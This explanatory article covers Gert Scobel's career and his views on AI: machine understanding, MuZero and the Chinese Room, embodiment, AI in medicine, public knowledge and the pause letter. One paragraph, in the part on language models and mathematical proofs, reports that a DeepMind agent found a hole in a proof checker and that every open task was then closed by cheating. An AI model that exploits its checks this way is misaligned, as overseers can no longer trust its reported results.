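# Gert Scobel on artificial intelligence: consciousness, risk and public debate in Germany

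## Gert Scobel's career, programmes and idea of wisdom

Gert Scobel is a German philosopher, author and science journalist. From 2008 to 2025 he presented *scobel*, a weekly discussion programme on 3sat, the cultural channel that public broadcasters in Germany, Austria and Switzerland run together. He also teaches philosophy at a university of applied sciences near Bonn. He covered artificial intelligence in television features as a young freelance journalist, and now addresses its ethics in his university work. On television he mostly questioned his guests, and he gives his own views in his books, solo talks on YouTube and podcast.

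### From theology to television

Scobel was born in Aachen in 1959 and studied philosophy and theology at the Jesuit college of Sankt Georgen in Frankfurt and in Berkeley, California. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Gert Scobel* places his Berkeley studies at the University of California, while Berlin Science Week's *Gert Scobel* (2025) places them at the Graduate Theological Union, a group of theological schools. He then taught briefly at the University of San Francisco.

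Scobel came to journalism through the magazine of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and radio. According to *Prof. Gert Scobel*, his profile on the Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg website, he trained at the regional broadcaster Hessischer Rundfunk in 1988 and 1989 and then worked freelance. His films for public television in those years covered business ethics, brain research and artificial intelligence research. Two fellowships for science journalists later took him to laboratories at a Max Planck institute for neuroscience near Munich in 1997, and in Göttingen and at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 2006.

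Viewers first got to know him through *Kulturzeit*, 3sat's weekday culture magazine, which he presented from its start in 1995. He appears to have left at the end of 2007, the date given in a 2018 brochure from ZDF, the national broadcaster that helps to run 3sat. Frankfurter Buchmesse also gives 2007. Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg gives 2014, but that year probably belongs to a different programme, the Sunday series *Sonntags – TV fürs Leben*, which Scobel hosted for ZDF from 2003 to 2014.

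While still at *Kulturzeit*, he helped found *nano*, 3sat's daily science magazine, and for two years he also presented the breakfast programme of ARD, the other national public broadcaster. In 2004 he took charge of *Delta*, a weekly magazine that looked at one subject from the perspective of several sciences. In 2005 he won a Grimme Prize, one of the main German television awards, for editing and presenting *Delta* and for presenting *Kulturzeit*. *Delta* ended early in 2008, and *scobel* followed it in April.

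### How an edition of *scobel* worked

The programme had a regular Thursday evening slot. At 20:15 3sat showed a 45-minute science documentary, and at 21:00 Scobel discussed its subject with guests for an hour. On four to six Thursdays a year, a different ARD programme filled the evening. Scobel was editorial director as well as presenter, so his work began long before the studio discussion.

The talk usually went beyond the film's topic. In autumn 2018, a documentary about a new generation of aid workers testing development projects with randomised controlled trials led to a discussion of what development policy is for. A film on what anaesthetics do in the brain preceded an edition on how people make decisions, and a film about the appeal of shooting as a hobby preceded a discussion of world peace. In each case, the evening moved from a finding, or a gap in the findings, to a question that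 research alone could not settle.

Scobel usually seems to have had three guests, whom the editors chose from fields that do not normally work together. For an edition on the microbes that live in the human body, he invited two scientists and a philosopher, according to Arvalus Therapeutics' *Lisa Osbelt-Block on television*. The guests for an edition on Kant's question "What can I know?" included a journalism researcher and a neuroscientist, according to Leibniz-HBI's *What Do I Need to Know?*. On 2 March 2017 the programme's subject was this approach itself, and Scobel asked how well interdisciplinary research, which applies the methods of several sciences to one question, works in practice. TU Dresden's *Gemeinsam zu neuen Erkenntnissen* (2017) lists the guests: Matthias Bergmann from an institute for social-ecological research, Gerhard Fettweis, who coordinated a large electronics centre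 in Dresden, and Matthias Kleiner, then president of the Leibniz Association of research institutes. Two of the three ran big organisations, which suited the programme announcement's emphasis on coordination and management as well as creativity.

ZDF counted more than 250 editions by 2018 and, in promoting the programme, described it as an open-minded, curious dialogue between experts. That spring the German Adult Education Association, which founded the Grimme Prize, gave Scobel its special honour. The jury said his kind of science journalism had become more important because facts were losing ground to "felt truths" as a basis for argument.

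### The YouTube channel, the end of the programme and the podcast

In 2020 3sat gave Scobel a YouTube channel of the same name. He spoke to the camera himself once a week, rather than questioning specialists, and supplemented these videos with conversations with guests. The nominating commission of the Grimme Online Award (2022) described the videos as analytical lectures, often tied to current events, on subjects including robots with consciousness, climate protection, art and the self. It liked the sober graphics and the contrast between slow thinking and a fast medium. The channel had more than 100,000 subscribers by then. The jury's prizes in the category "knowledge and education" went to two other projects, but Scobel won the audience prize.

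The difference between the two formats matters a good deal when judging what Scobel himself thinks. A presenter may put forward a view he rejects in order to hear the response, but he has less reason to do so when speaking alone to a camera from his own script.

The channel's time under 3sat ended in 2024 and the television programme ended in 2025, according to *About Gert Scobel* by phil.cologne, the Cologne philosophy festival that Scobel co-founded in 2013. 3sat replaced *scobel* with *NANO Talk*, whose hosts, the journalist Stephanie Rohde and, since September 2025, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, take turns. Buyx is a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), and one of the first editions was about AI, according to MCML's *Alena Buyx Joins 3sat's NANO Talk as New Co-Host* (2025). The new programme has kept much of the old design. For example, according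 to Universität Basel's *Oliver Nachtwey im NANO Talk*, a sociologist, a historian and a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI discussed on 9 April 2026 whether free elections can lead to a new fascism.

Scobel continued without a broadcaster. Probono Fernsehproduktion makes his podcast, and three non-profit organisations pay for it: the Udo Keller Foundation, which also supports phil.cologne, a foundation for the protection of the sea, and an institute for mindfulness. The credits of the episode *Alles nur Fiktion?* (January 2026) list him as presenter, researcher and scriptwriter. New episodes come out on Thursdays, the day his television programme used to air. Some are solo talks of about 25 minutes, and others are interviews. An interview about American foreign policy ran for just over an hour with the journalist Rieke Havertz as the only guest, whereas the 3sat programme would have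 had three. In December 2025 there was also an Advent calendar with a daily philosophical quotation, which ended on Christmas Eve with Kant's call to have the courage to use one's own understanding.

### Complexity and wisdom

Scobel's book *Weisheit* ("Wisdom"), whose subtitle translates as "on what we lack", appeared in 2008, the year *scobel* began. He uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to judge and act well in complex situations. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, because someone who knows all its parts can predict what it will do next. A financial market is complex because its many parts react to one another, which makes the whole hard to predict or steer, even for people who know the parts well.

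Scobel explains his reasoning most clearly in a conversation with Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin who studies how people decide under uncertainty. ZDF published it in 2018 ahead of the edition on decisions. Scobel argues that the world is so complex that nobody has, or can have, a proper overview of it. People in earlier times had no such overview either, but customs and religious rituals made some of their decisions for them, such as when to sow. Many of those customs are gone, and science has replaced them with forecasts based on probabilities. Scobel doubts that such models can do justice to the complexity they describe. People therefore have to decide without the full picture and without a tradition that decides for them, and he thinks they need wisdom to do so.

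The case for using several disciplines follows from the same limit. A randomised trial can show whether an aid project raises incomes in a village, but not whether aid should serve the poorest or keep people from having to flee their country. A government has to settle both questions in one budget. Each discipline can explain part of such a problem with some precision, but almost none of the rest.

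Scobel also sees a gap between knowing and doing. He told Hertwig that everyone knows what people should stop doing to the environment, yet they carry on. More research will not close this gap, which is one reason he treats wisdom as a practice as well as a theory. His university project on wisdom includes research on meditation and on mindfulness, the trained habit of attending to what is happening in one's own mind. The subtitle of his book *NichtDenken* ("Not-Thinking", 2018) refers to mindfulness and the transformation of body, mind and society. Not-thinking is a Zen Buddhist expression for a state in meditation in which thoughts still arise but the meditator neither pursues nor fights them. Mindfulness can also help people judge well. Scobel told Hertwig that people often deny facts, or never take them in, because they want to keep their opinion. Someone who notices that urge as it happens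 has at least a chance of resisting it.

Scobel wrote *Zwischen Gut und Böse* ("Between Good and Evil", 2021) with Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn. The book's subtitle describes it as a "philosophy of the radical middle". The word "radical" suggests a principled refusal to sort every question into one of two categories, rather than a compromise between two camps.

All this reflects Scobel's view that human knowledge has no final foundation, which he set out in *Der fliegende Teppich* ("The Flying Carpet", 2017) and took up again in the podcast in January 2026. He argues from the Münchhausen trilemma, named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Anyone who tries to justify a belief completely must either give a reason for every reason without end, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere and declare that point beyond question.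 None of these provides a foundation. Yet Scobel holds that people do not fall, because a fabric of patterns, stories and useful fictions carries them like a carpet in the air. He draws on the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, never in dry dock, and on Plato, for whom statecraft was an art of weaving. If this is right, no single science can be the foundation for the others, which is a further reason to bring several of them together.

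An obvious objection to "wisdom" is that it is too vague to guide anyone, since two people can both claim to judge wisely and then do opposite things. The older theory of decision does better on this point. Benjamin Franklin recommended writing down all the reasons for and against an option and giving each a weight. The modern version multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total, a calculation anyone can check.

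Hertwig's research strengthens the complaint, although he does not aim it at Scobel. Elaborate forecasting models have many adjustable quantities and need a great deal of stable information, which a changing world often fails to supply. He reports that on financial markets, simple rules that use very little information and do not try to estimate probabilities often do well and sometimes beat the complex models. Scobel objected, asking whether scientists have a duty to recommend the complex models, since these are the most exact ones available. This was a presenter's question, somewhat at odds with the doubts he had expressed about such models a few minutes earlier. Hertwig agreed only up to a point. He said the choice should depend on which method works under which conditions, and that researchers can find this out with simulations and real data. Scobel then asked where sensible simplification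 ends and populism begins, with Donald Trump as his example. Hertwig called it a difficult question. He said manipulators can oversimplify, but they can also make a matter so opaque that people have to trust some authority. He added that people learn from their own and others' experience what they can safely leave out.

This last answer gives Scobel's idea some support, because simple rules work only if somebody picks the right one for the situation, and picking well looks very much like what he calls wisdom. The flying carpet also supports it, since a person who thinks that knowledge has no final foundation will not expect a formula that settles every choice in advance. But Neurath's sailors, who have no dry dock, still need a way to tell a sound plank from a rotten one. Hertwig can say what evidence would show that a rule is bad. To make "wisdom" equally useful, Scobel would have to say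 what counts as a failure of it. His most practical suggestion in the conversation was that schools should teach people to check their own opinions and sources. Hertwig agreed and calls this "boosting", in contrast to "nudging", where the state arranges choices so that people are more likely to make the desired one. Boosting is sensible as education but does not help much with urgent decisions.

### The post at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg

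Scobel has been professor of philosophy and interdisciplinarity at the Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg in Sankt Augustin since 2016. He had already taught the same themes at the University of Duisburg, in courses on politics as a complex system and on surveillance and internet policy. In 2013 he also led an interdisciplinary course on "wicked problems", complexity and wisdom with Bettina Bläsing of Bielefeld University and Thomas Christaller, a director at the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research. People cannot agree on how to define a wicked problem, so they also disagree about what would solve it.

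He belongs to the directorate of the Centre for Ethics and Responsibility, which the university set up in spring 2018. One of its tasks is to define what responsibility scientists and students have, above all in technical subjects. Scobel thinks this involves much more than honest research, and that engineering students also have responsibilities to society, nature and politics. When he describes his work, he puts "self-learning" algorithms and "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks.

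He lists three projects there. Two of them concern life in a complex world and research on wisdom. In the third, on the ethics of algorithms, he asks what an ethical foundation for AI, information and the information society would look like. So far he has not listed any principles in answer, and his own view of knowledge sets a high bar for calling anything a foundation. The technology has also changed since the centre opened. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers by repeating such predictions. Programmers do not write those answers as rules that an ethics committee could review beforehand. Scobel has since discussed these systems directly in videos on ChatGPT and on machine minds.

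## Whether machines can think or be conscious

Scobel made a video about robots with consciousness before ChatGPT existed. He returned to the subject in the podcast, with at least four episodes on AI between March and June 2026, two of them solo talks and two interviews. The published descriptions contain questions and chapter titles, and one has a reading list. Because the descriptions also advertise the episodes, a bold phrase in one is weaker evidence of what Scobel thinks than an argument he makes at length.

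The first of the four episodes, on 12 March, was *Warum der Westen KI völlig falsch versteht* ("Why the West gets AI completely wrong"), an 82-minute conversation between Scobel and Markus Gabriel, his co-author on an earlier book. *Trump vs. KI* followed on 19 March, a solo talk about Claude, the large language model of the American company Anthropic, with a chapter on whether an AI can be virtuous. On 26 March came *Kybernetik*, an interview with Anna-Verena Nosthoff about cybernetics, the science of control and feedback that grew out of the Second World War, and about what it means to think of people as machines. The most philosophical of the four is *MuZero: Eine KI besiegt die Welt* ("An AI defeats the world"), a 40-minute talk of 11 June in which Scobel uses a game-playing program to ask what understanding is.

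### Three questions in one

"Can machines think?" combines questions that need different evidence. Outsiders can test whether a system solves problems. Whether it understands what it is doing is harder to settle, because people disagree about what understanding is. Phenomenal consciousness is a further question. It means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee, which a pocket calculator presumably lacks. A system might solve problems and understand what it is doing without having any such experience.

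Scobel clearly thinks machines can solve problems. MuZero reached world-class level in several games, and he calls it one of the most astonishing developments in modern AI. His episodes differ on whether machines can understand. The description of the Claude episode presents Claude as a system that its makers programmed to understand values, which assumes that it can understand. The MuZero episode, three months later, treats understanding as an open problem and includes the best-known argument that no program understands anything. Scobel also asks whether intelligence needs consciousness at all, but none of the descriptions gives his answer or says whether he thinks a machine could be conscious.

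### How MuZero plays

MuZero is the last in a series of programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Scobel's reading list includes the paper on each. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. These three programs were given the rules. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, was not, and it also learned Atari video games. Scobel also cites John Tromp's work on the number of legal positions in Go, which is about 2 × 10^170. No computer can search them all, so a program has to select which lines of play to examine.

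MuZero does this with three neural networks, mathematical functions whose many adjustable numbers the program tunes in training. The representation network, h, turns the current position o into a list of numbers, the hidden state s. The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move a, and predicts the next hidden state and any points r that the move would earn. The prediction network, f, estimates from a hidden state which moves look promising (p) and how the game is likely to end (v):

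s₀ = h(o); (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ); (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

MuZero repeatedly applies g and f to simulate possible continuations in its own model before it moves. In training, it compares those predictions with what happened and updates all three networks together.

"Without knowing the rules" needs a small qualification. MuZero receives from the game software a list of legal moves in the current position and, at the end, the result of the game. It gets no such list for the later positions it considers when planning, so it has to learn from experience what is legal there. The episode's opening claim that MuZero defeats the best humans is also slightly simplified, since in the board games MuZero was mainly compared with AlphaZero, which was already far stronger than any person.

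### The argument of the MuZero episode

Scobel's outline moves from the program's success to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese characters to one another. People outside pass in questions, he looks up what to pass back, and they take him for a fluent speaker, though he understands none of it. A program also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running one can never be enough for understanding.

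With the connecting steps filled in, the argument of the episode runs roughly like this:

1. MuZero plays at world-class level although nobody gave it the rules.
2. It does so by means of a model it has built itself and by weighing probabilities.
3. A system can produce the right answers by following a procedure without understanding them.
4. Nothing in MuZero's success shows that it does more than follow a procedure.
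5. So its success proves that it can solve problems, but not that it understands or is conscious.

Scobel directly states the claims about MuZero's play and its model. The conclusion is a reconstruction, because he only asks what understanding is and where people and machines really differ.

His natural opponents are functionalists, who hold that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of what causes it, what it leads to and how it combines with other states. On this view the material is irrelevant, and silicon could in principle support mental states as well as nerve cells do. Similarly, a bottle cap can serve as the king in a chess game if both players move it as a king.

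A functionalist would see more significance in MuZero's playing strength than Scobel does. Minds look ahead, compare options and learn from losses, so on this view a system that does these things already has a small part of what it takes to have a mind.

The model that MuZero builds for itself gives the functionalist the most support. On this account, understanding a game is largely knowing how it would continue after different moves. A critic can answer that MuZero's hidden state need not resemble a board, because training shapes it only to predict results, points and good moves. Scobel calls it the world model that nobody knows in one of his chapter titles. But grandmasters cannot fully explain how they judge a position either.

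Michael Franke, a linguist and computer scientist in Tübingen, offers a sharper test in Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing. Researchers trained a small language model on sequences of chess moves, and it learned where the pieces stand and how they may move. Franke still doubts that it has anything like a human concept of chess. A person who has seen two or three moves of a newly invented piece can play with it, whereas such a model would need almost complete retraining, as would MuZero. It is a good test, but it is consistent with functionalism because it measures what a system can do. By the same standard, a machine that passed it would count as understanding.

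The usual reply to the Chinese Room is that the man is only one part of a system, and the candidate for understanding is the whole system of man, book and paper. Searle answered that the man could learn the book by heart and work outdoors, so that he would be the whole system, and he still would not know a word of Chinese. Functionalists reply that he would then be running a second system whose knowledge he cannot access. *Chinesische Zimmer, Turnhallen und Gehirne* (2013) discusses another objection, which contrasts conventional computers with neural networks whose architecture is modelled on animal brains. MuZero uses networks of this kind, but that alone does not exempt it from Searle's argument, because with enough patience the man could work out its three networks by hand without learning anything about Go.

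So premise 3 depends on whether a whole can understand something that its working parts do not. This seems to happen in brains, since no single nerve cell understands German. Searle therefore can't prove that the system doesn't understand merely by showing that the man doesn't. The brain example doesn't show that the room understands, however, and Scobel's position is defensible as long as premise 4 says only that nobody has *shown* that MuZero understands.

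The two sides agree that MuZero is not conscious, but for different reasons. Searle would say that no program is conscious merely by running. Many functionalists would say that MuZero lacks the functions they connect with experience, such as keeping track of its own states and making them available for many different purposes. They disagree about later machines that might have those functions. MuZero also shows why intelligence and consciousness need to be treated as separate questions. *Chinesische Zimmer, Turnhallen und Gehirne* treats mind, consciousness, intelligence and semantics as equivalent, so that whatever has one has them all. This is hard to maintain for MuZero unless one accepts either that it is not intelligent in any sense or that it is conscious.

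### Thomas Fuchs and the living body

Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher at Heidelberg, thinks functionalism leaves out the main thing, which is that the mind depends on a living body and its needs. He defended this view, known as embodiment, in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology podcast in September 2020, not on one of Scobel's programmes. Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) edited the transcript, *Ohne Leben kein Bewusstsein* ("No consciousness without life").

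The host, Karsten Wendland, laid out cards labelled consciousness, self-consciousness, mind, psyche and soul, along with a blank one. Fuchs wanted "life" on the blank card. He had already explained that a person who wakes up comes out of sleep, and that even deep, dreamless sleep is a way of being alive. A phone leaving sleep mode has no such past, because nothing in it lives. Fuchs doesn't mind people scolding their laptops or saying that a robot mower is short of energy, provided they know it is a metaphor, but he objects when someone believes that a mower with a failing battery is suffering.

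Wendland then asked whether machines might be like patients with locked-in syndrome, with more going on inside than anyone outside notices. These patients are fully conscious but cannot move, and some cannot even blink. Fuchs replied that people do not rely on the blink alone with such a patient, because they know they are dealing with a living human being who still meets the conditions for consciousness.

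This is a strong answer to anyone who infers experience from behaviour, especially in chatbots, which learn from text in which people describe their feelings and so can produce such descriptions whether or not they have any feelings. It does less to show that consciousness requires life. Every conscious being known so far is alive, but until a few years ago so was everything that could hold a long conversation. A functionalist will also ask which feature of life consciousness depends on. If it is that an organism has to keep itself going and can fail, engineers might build a machine with the same feature.

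Fuchs calls consciousness in a computer a simulation. He thinks the mind is like a storm, which makes nobody wet when a computer simulates it. Functionalists think the mind is like addition, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. No experiment has yet shown which view is right.

Other guests in the Karlsruhe series took different positions. The neuroscientist Christof Koch regards consciousness as a causal power of physical systems and, according to the title of his episode, not a clever programming hack. In his view, an ordinary computer would lack experience however well it imitated a person, but a machine with the right physical structure might have it. According to the title of the roboticist Junichi Takeno's episode, robots would soon be conscious.

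Scobel's interest in Zen brings him close to a Buddhist version of the embodiment argument. Belshaw's *We humans are limited to having only one perspective at a time* quotes an essay by the monk Shoukei Matsumoto, who works on AI and Buddhism according to the University of Bonn's *Shoukei Matsumoto*. Matsumoto thinks brains and AI are alike in working with probabilities, but that humans, because they have bodies, always speak as someone from somewhere, while AI speaks as no one from nowhere. Fuchs would accept this difference, but Matsumoto does not see it as a defect, because a partner without a fixed standpoint can help people notice their own. Matsumoto also reports that ChatGPT, asked about time, answered that time does not exist for it. The answer prompted a useful thought in Matsumoto, but it is not evidence about ChatGPT, which could have produced the opposite answer just as fluently.

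### Markus Gabriel's change of emphasis

Gabriel goes furthest of the podcast's guests in crediting machines with mental abilities. As recently as 2024, he and Scheu conceded in *The New Ethics of AI* that AI may not be truly intelligent in the way people are. In his conversation with Scobel in March 2026, Gabriel argued that language models are more than cold machines. The episode's thesis is that the AI revolution is emotional and ethical as well as technical.

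Lüber (2026) explains the reasoning in *Does the world even exist?*. A language model converts a book into a mathematical "space of meaning" and can find patterns and analogies there that go beyond the stated facts. Gabriel says this makes such models capable of emotional intelligence, and that besides predicting words, they can read who people are from their language. He therefore wants an "ethics with AI", a continuing conversation between human and machine intelligence. If the headline of Bos's report, *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“*, is accurate, he went further at a phil.cologne debate in June 2026 and wanted to leave moral questions to AI. Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel* puts the claim more mildly, saying that AI can improve people's moral judgement.

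This is a fairly functionalist answer to the question about understanding. Others can test whether a system recognises from a few lines that the writer is ashamed and responds fittingly. Having this skill does not show that the system feels anything, just as a good poker player need not feel the fear they spot in an opponent. The argument is weakest where it moves from a space of meaning to an ability to read people. Language models do represent words and passages as positions in a mathematical space, but so did much older, cruder programs that nobody would call emotionally intelligent. Gabriel needs to explain what the newer models do with that space that the older programs did not.

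### Claims about language models, 2023 to 2026

Statements about what language models cannot do go out of date quickly, so their dates matter. In *AGI und Alignment*, a Science Media Center Germany briefing on 1 December 2023, the computer scientist Kristian Kersting joked about embodiment, saying that ChatGPT had just turned one and still could not blow out a birthday candle. A language model on its own still cannot do this, but that does not limit what it can work out.

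The claims of 13 August 2025, made the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, were riskier. The AI researcher Holger Hoos told the Science Media Center Germany that such systems were still very, very bad at logical reasoning compared with people. Franke saw no deep technical advance in GPT-5 and listed connected gaps in logical inference, knowledge of causes, and applying what one has learned in unfamiliar settings. He expected that closing them would take far-reaching conceptual changes. The third expert, Thilo Hagendorff, who works on AI ethics in Stuttgart, shared the disappointment but warned against giving in to it, because the trend of the previous three or four years was clear.

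Hagendorff's caution has held up best. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Hochwarth (2026) reported in *10.000 KI-Agenten lösen Navier-Stokes-Rätsel, wenn der Beweis hält* that 10,000 AI agents had produced it. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations for fluid flow break down, with speeds growing without limit. Hochwarth's headline made the news conditional on the proof holding up, and a computer has checked the proof. Whatever was true of GPT-5, AI systems can no longer be called poor at logical reasoning. The proof does not settle Franke's separate point about learning from very few examples.

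Some German researchers still see basic limits. In an interview of 29 September 2026 with the Humanistischer Pressedienst, *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“*, the neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg argued that machines cannot develop real autonomy unless they are at home in a physical and social environment. The Navier–Stokes proof does not refute this, since people chose the problem. But his claim concerns where a system's goals come from, whereas the one Hoos made a year earlier concerned how well a system reasons.

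Such a proof leaves the question of consciousness open because of how a computer checks it. The checking program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, so it would accept the same lines from a mathematician, a group of agents or a random generator that produced them by chance. This makes an accepted proof excellent evidence about the result and, as long as the checker is sound, about the ability to reach it. Checkers are not always sound. Stockhausen reported in September 2026 that one of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on proofs had found a hole in the checking system, and that 27 minutes later every open task had been closed by cheating.

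To learn whether the agents experience anything, one would need a theory of which processes produce experience and would then have to look for those processes in the agents. The proof is compatible with both a functionalist's view and Fuchs's. A functionalist might look for a lasting model of the self or for states that play the role of pain, while Fuchs would rule out experience without looking, because the agents are not alive.

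## The dangers of AI and its effects on society

AI can miss a tumour or spread a lie without being conscious. On television, Scobel discussed such dangers one field at a time, with specialists from each field in the studio. Since his programme ended, he has taken up broader political questions in his podcast and at phil.cologne. The warning that people could lose control of AI altogether came from others, mostly computer scientists and American institutes.

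### AI in medicine

In June 2024, an edition of *scobel* dealt with AI in health care. Dortmund University of Applied Sciences and Arts calls it *Healthy through AI* in its English account. The guests included Britta Böckmann, a computer scientist and professor at the university who works on telemedicine and on software that supports doctors' decisions, and Björn Ommer of LMU Munich, whose group developed the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Neither the Dortmund account nor MCML's *Björn Ommer About AI in Medicine and Healtcare* (2024) attributes particular points to particular speakers, so what follows is the panel's agenda, not the opinion of either guest.

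The hopes for AI in medicine were more precise diagnoses, treatment tailored to the individual patient and more efficient care. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) position paper *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025) mentions radiology as a use that attracts a lot of public attention. It adds that Germany clearly has catching up to do in digitising its health system, and any use of AI there depends on digital records.

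According to MCML, the guests also discussed whether the data from which medical AI learns are diverse enough. To take a hypothetical case, a program for spotting skin cancer might examine 900 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin. If it is right about 95 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second, its overall accuracy looks respectable at 92.5 per cent, even though it is wrong about almost one in three patients with dark skin. A regulator would notice this only if the manufacturer had to report the results for each group separately.

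Better data would help, but data protection, the panel's other topic, makes it harder to obtain. Developers most need records from patients who are rare in their collections, and these patients are the easiest to identify. Even without a name, a rare disease, a year of birth and a postcode may together identify one person. As a partial solution, each hospital can train the model on its own computers and share only the model's adjusted numbers. The records then stay at the hospital, although an attacker can sometimes work out details about patients from those numbers.

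The agenda also included the future role of doctors. The obvious arrangement is for doctors to make the final decision based on the program's suggestions, which keeps a person responsible but works only if the doctor really checks them. A doctor who has seen the program read many scans correctly will probably check the next one less carefully, and young doctors who never read easy scans may not learn to read difficult ones.

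Many patients have since begun to consult an AI before they see a doctor. At a press briefing in April 2026, transcribed in Science Media Center's *Chatbots als Erstkontakt bei medizinischen Fragen* (2026), an expert estimated that about half of people had tried asking a chatbot about their own health. The expert thought the real figure might be higher, because use had grown a lot and search engines now include AI answers. Patients typically enter their symptoms and ask whether they are serious enough to see a doctor. A doctor who makes the final decision can overrule a program's reading of a scan, but can't overrule a chatbot's advice if that advice keeps the patient at home.

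### What people can know

The edition *Was kann ich wissen?* ("What can I know?") took its title from Kant. Scobel's guests were Wiebke Loosen, who studies journalism in Hamburg; the neuroscientist Maren Urner, who co-founded the online magazine *Perspective Daily*; and Marcus Willaschek, a Kant scholar in Frankfurt. The programme text, which Leibniz-HBI reproduces, is about who checks a claim before the public hears it, and does not mention AI.

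For most of the twentieth century, anyone who wanted a large audience needed a newspaper, publisher or broadcaster, where an editor could reject their work. Researchers call this gatekeeping. People can now reach an audience on TikTok and Telegram without it, and the programme text expresses concern that news selected and checked by common rules is losing its importance. It describes a similar change in science, where researchers increasingly bypass journals and their usual peer review. The text links both developments to democracy, arguing that knowledge is the basis of a stable democracy and that ignorance often leads to upheaval.

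The text also says that no absolute truth applies equally to everyone and that science and journalism offer only approximations of reality, some better than others. This is awkward in a programme about fake news, because a conspiracy theorist could agree that everyone has their own truth. But one approximation can be better than another only if there is a reality to approximate, so the text still leaves room for calling a report false. Kant himself was stricter. He limited human knowledge to the world as it appears to beings with our senses and concepts, but he thought a judgement within that limit could be valid for everybody.

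The text sounds like Scobel's own view that knowledge has no final foundation. But it announces a discussion, and its most worrying sentences are questions about whether a world without journalism is coming and whether science is losing its credibility. Scobel has himself become an example of the change, since his podcast reaches listeners without a broadcaster. He is a trained journalist, but people who have never checked a source can reach listeners the same way.

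Scobel discussed a related subject in a public conversation with Markus Gabriel, which Rausgegangen announced as *Über Sinn, Unsinn, Subjektivität und die Rettung der Demokratie* ("On Sense, Nonsense, Subjectivity and Saving Democracy"). The organisers' text describes the possibility of being wrong as part of being a subject, and therefore as part of any search for truth. It presents Gabriel's philosophy, with Scobel as his conversation partner.

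Language models have made the gatekeeping problem harder. In experiments, chatbots have been as persuasive as people, and sometimes more persuasive. Readers can publicly dispute a misleading article, but when a chatbot makes the same argument in a private conversation, no editor sees it beforehand and nobody else is there to object. Scobel's proposal that schools teach people to check their opinions and sources helps less here than with a forged news report, because the chatbot can answer each doubt as it comes up. However, a persuasive chatbot can also talk someone out of a false belief.

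### Work, Europe and political power

When Scobel talked to Gabriel on the podcast in March 2026, their subjects included automation and whether Europe has to find its own way in the age of AI. Scobel does not appear to have said publicly how many jobs he expects AI to replace or which rules he would want for it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presented the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can carry out a wide range of real projects that people do on computers. A high score would show that a company could hand such work over to AI, but not how many people would lose their jobs, because that also depends on demand. If translation becomes much cheaper, for example, customers may order more of it, and some of the additional texts will need a human editor.

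The European Union can set conditions for any AI product sold there, wherever the manufacturer is based. This gives it influence over American companies as long as they want European customers. That influence does not give Europe a leading model of its own, so a European hospital or ministry that relies on an American one would have a problem if the company or the US government cut off access. "Its own way" could mean stricter rules, European models or both, and rules and models cost very different amounts.

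On 12 June 2026, Scobel moderated an evening on AI at phil.COLOGNE, where political power was a main theme. phil.COLOGNE's *The Long Night of Artificial Intelligence* introduced AI as something that writes, decides, diagnoses and monitors. The guests were Gabriel; Roberto Simanowski, who has written on what happens to meaning when algorithms do the writing; Sibylle Anderl, who distrusts the comfort that progress brings; the analyst Antonia Hmaidi, who covered geopolitics; and Rainer Mühlhoff, who wrote a book on AI and "the new fascism". Mühlhoff (2026) notes in *At phil.COLOGNE 2026* that he had already spoken about his subject to upper-secondary pupils that morning. Bos reported that the discussion lasted three hours.

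Gabriel's wish to give AI a part in moral questions raises a problem that belongs to Mühlhoff's subject. A company that trains a model strongly influences the moral advice the model gives to millions of people, and a government may be able to pressure the company. Gabriel would need to explain who controls the AI before anyone follows its advice. The announcement advertised six perspectives but named only five guests. The sixth was probably Scobel's, which the announcement does not describe. It calls the questions existential as well as political and ethical, but none of the themes listed for the five guests is the loss of human control over AI.

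### The pause letter and superintelligence

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* brought that danger to wide public attention. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said outsiders should be able to verify the pause and governments should impose one if the companies refused. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to agree on safety rules, but the companies did not stop training.

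The letter's first questions are whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether people should automate even fulfilling work. Questions about nonhuman minds that could outsmart people and about losing control of civilisation come later, although people remember the letter mainly for its warning about machines that might replace humanity. Its conclusion is that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Scobel does not appear to have commented on the letter in public, although *Was kann ich wissen?* dealt with the worry about untruth without mentioning machines.

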